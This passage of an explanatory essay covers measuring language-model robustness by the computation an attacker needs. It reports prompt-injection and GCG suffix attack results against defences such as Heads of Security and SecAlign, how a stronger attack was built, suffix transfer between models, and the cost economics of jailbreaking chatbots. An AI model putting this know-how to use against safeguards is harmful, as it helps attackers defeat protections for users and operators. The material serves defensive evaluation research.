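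The extra text helped the most robust model far more than the others. McDonald and colleagues argue that a model can follow a protective instruction only if it can still interpret the altered image, and that adversarial training makes this possible.

Computation itself probably wasn't responsible for the gain. The repeated sentence contains the right answer, which a developer usually wouldn't know in advance. When McDonald and colleagues added random tokens instead, the gain was much smaller and didn't grow steadily. They take this as evidence that the content of the added text matters, which seems right.

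Whatever the measure of effort, a failed attack gives only a lower bound on the effort needed. Each attack here was limited to 100 steps, so one that failed might have needed 101 steps or a million. McDonald and colleagues print a dash where attacks failed, but some of their averages seem to include failures. One average over 24 runs is 98.6 steps with a standard error of 1.4, which matches 23 failures entered as 100 and one success at about step 66. If so, such averages are also lower bounds.

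Leaving out the failures would be worse. Suppose an evaluator runs four attacks on each of two defences, with a limit of 100 steps.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to success | 20, 30, 40, failed | 20, failed, failed, failed |
| Average of the successes | 30 | 20 |
| Average with failures entered as 100 | 47.5 | 80 |
| Median | 35 | over 100 |

Averaging only the successful attacks favours A, although B withstood three attacks and A only one. Counting each failure as 100, the limit, gives a sensible order here, but the result then depends on where the evaluator set that limit. The median doesn't depend on the limit if more than half the attacks succeeded. Otherwise, the evaluator can still report that the median is above the limit. The computation needed to reach 50% success works in the same way. Publishing the whole curve of success rate against computation is better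 still, as with robustness curves.

### A threefold difference, and one too small to see

Measuring the attacker's effort can distinguish defences that look almost equal at a fixed budget. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that a language model will read. Their defence, also called Heads of Security, adjusts how much each part of the model attends to untrusted text. They compared it with SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore planted instructions.

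On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, the white-box attack could use up to $10^{17}$ operations on each example. At that limit, it succeeded on 95% of examples in the InjecAgent test with no defence, 100% with SecAlign and 90% with Heads of Security. But reaching 50% took about $3 \times 10^{16}$ operations with Heads of Security and under $10^{16}$ with SecAlign or no defence. In AgentDojo, a second test, it took about $6 \times 10^{16}$ with Heads of Security and $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ to $2.3 \times 10^{16}$ in the other two cases. Heads of Security therefore roughly tripled the computation needed to reach 50%, while SecAlign added almost nothing.

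If the processor imagined above costs $2 an hour, the AgentDojo figures come to 33 cents with Heads of Security and about 12 cents without it. Costs this small might deter someone sending millions of separately designed attacks, but not someone trying to empty a bank account.

Attacking a larger model takes more computation, for the evaluator as well as the attacker. On Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, Shilov and colleagues raised the limit to $5 \times 10^{18}$ operations per attack, or about 14 hours on the same processor, and so could test only 20 examples. The attack succeeded on 12 with no defence, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with Heads of Security. They conclude that these results can't rank the two defences, which differ by one example, but that both defences help. The second conclusion is also uncertain, because if a defence had no effect and the runs were independent, a gap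 as large as 12 against 6 would still arise about 11% of the time.

If the true success rates were 30% and 35%, an evaluator would need roughly 1,400 examples per defence to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Each example can take up to 14 processor hours, so testing both defences could take nearly 40,000. The more computation a defence forces an attacker to use, the harder it is to measure the increase.

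### How a better attack changes the figures

Shilov and colleagues developed their attack from an earlier one by having a language model propose and test 50 variants against Heads of Security. They also ran the earlier attack with the same budget, which shows how much a measurement can change when only the attack differs.

In AgentDojo, the earlier attack succeeded on 71% of examples with SecAlign and 55% with no defence, which suggests that SecAlign made the model easier to attack. With the improved attack, the figures were 83% and 82%, so the gap almost disappeared. Success rose even more for Heads of Security in InjecAgent, from 2% to 90%. An evaluator with only the earlier attack would have reported that $10^{17}$ operations were almost never enough, but the improved attack needed less than a third of that for half the examples.

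The improved attack tested SecAlign less thoroughly than Heads of Security, because all 50 variants were aimed at Heads of Security. A similar search against SecAlign might lower its figure and widen the threefold gap, or another 50 variants against Heads of Security might close it.

None of these figures includes the computation used to develop the attack. Each of the 50 variants could use $10^{17}$ operations on each of six trial examples, so testing them all took up to $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations, as much as 300 full-length attacks. The language model that wrote the variants used more. Anyone who later downloads the attack code does not have to repeat this computation.

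Attackers can reuse the results of a search as well as its code. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on a model with half a billion weights and tried the resulting suffixes on Qwen3-8B, which has about 16 times as many. The suffixes worked on 15% of requests. Using more computation on the small model didn't raise that figure much, so it never reached 50%, but the attacker didn't have to run a search on the large model.

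### When attacker and defender both spend more

Whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage in future depends on how fast each side's computing needs grow. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using language models that they had turned into classifiers, including spam filters. They attacked by using GCG to add ten tokens to an email, and defended with adversarial training. For each amount of adversarial training, they found how much computation per email an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time.

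Plotted with both amounts on logarithmic scales, the results for each model lay close to a line with a slope below 1. If $D$ is the defender's computation and $A$ is the attacker's, such a line means

$$A = c\,D^{s}, \qquad s < 1.$$

With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who uses 100 times as much computation forces the attacker to use only 10 times as much. If both sides double their computation, attacks succeed more often.

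That doesn't make defence a poor use of computation, because the defender trains the model once for all the emails it will ever receive, whereas $A$ is the computation needed to attack one email. In one experiment on spam, Howe and colleagues used 0.001% of the computation of the model's original training for adversarial training. An attack using a tenth as much computation as the adversarial training succeeded about half the time beforehand and less than 10% of the time afterwards. The computation of ten such attacks was therefore enough to protect the filter against most attacks of that size. Defence compares less well if one suffix works on many emails, since the attacker then also does the computation only once.

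The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. Howe and colleagues say that defence could eventually need less computation than attack if this trend continues, but their largest model had about 12 billion weights, and the trend may not hold for much larger ones. Training against suffixes also gave no model reliable protection when the attacker put the added tokens at the start of the text instead of the end.

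### Large models cost more to attack

A larger model needs more operations to process the same text, so attacking it takes more computation even if the number of steps is the same. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computation GCG needed to reach 50% success rose 20-fold between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5. The largest is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so most of the rise comes from the extra computation in each step. For JailBroken, which needs few operations per step, the rise was only 2.8-fold. Howe and colleagues likewise found that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes withstood similar numbers of steps, although the larger ones always took more operations to attack.

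To compare models of different sizes fairly, they divided the attacker's computation by the computation used in the model's original training. They used the Pythia family of models, which were all trained on the same amount of text, so both quantities grow in proportion to the number of weights and the effect of size cancels out. This correction is right for testing whether larger models are intrinsically more robust. The uncorrected figure is better for a company estimating its own costs or the attacker's, because a real attacker must pay for the extra operations.

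### What a dated figure is good for

An effort figure describes the attack that took the least computation among those tried by a certain date. Locks and safes have similar ratings, which buyers find useful even though burglars' tools improve. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that real attackers have limited budgets and want a return on them, so a defender doesn't need perfect robustness if attacks cost more than they are worth.

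Suppose a shop's chatbot can be tricked into giving a $5 discount, and the cheapest known attack takes $5 \times 10^{18}$ operations, which cost $28 on the rented processor. The shop can reasonably launch the chatbot, provided each attack yields only one discount. If other customers can copy a working message and each get $5 off, the attack becomes profitable once six people use it. If a new method cuts the cost tenfold, to $2.80, a single discount makes it profitable. The shop therefore needs to repeat the test when better attacks appear, and to be able to cancel discounts in the meantime.

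The argument is much weaker when one success does lasting harm. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs the answer only once and may be willing to spend thousands of dollars to get it. A high computation figure also does not help against people who write jailbreaks by hand, since their method uses hardly any computation.

### A number that no new algorithm can change

Suppose that a spam filter checks an email of 100 words and blocks it if it contains any of five particular words. A spammer who may only remove words has to remove all five, so the minimum change count is 5. The effort of finding them depends on the method:

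- Trying every set of five words could take about 75 million emails.
- The halving search described earlier, repeated for each of the five words, takes at most 35 emails.
- A white-box attacker reads the five words from the filter and sends no test emails at all.

The count is 5 in every case, and a developer can change it only by changing the filter. The attacker's effort, however, fell from 75 million emails to none with the same filter.

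For large networks, published change counts and published effort figures both fall when attacks improve. A certificate can limit how far a change count will fall, but nobody has a comparable proof that attacking a particular large network takes at least a certain number of operations. Such a minimum would mean little for a single known input, because once someone has published a successful attack, others need only copy it. An effort figure makes sense only for inputs that nobody has attacked yet, and for attackers who start with stated knowledge and tools.

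Gradient masking leaves the true count unchanged but makes attacks require more computation until somebody finds a way round it, so an effort figure correctly shows some protection during that time. A spam filter's developer may care more about the count, since it will still be valid next year. For a chatbot that accepts any text, the count may not reflect how difficult the attack is, because pasting in 500 extra words is as easy as pasting in five.
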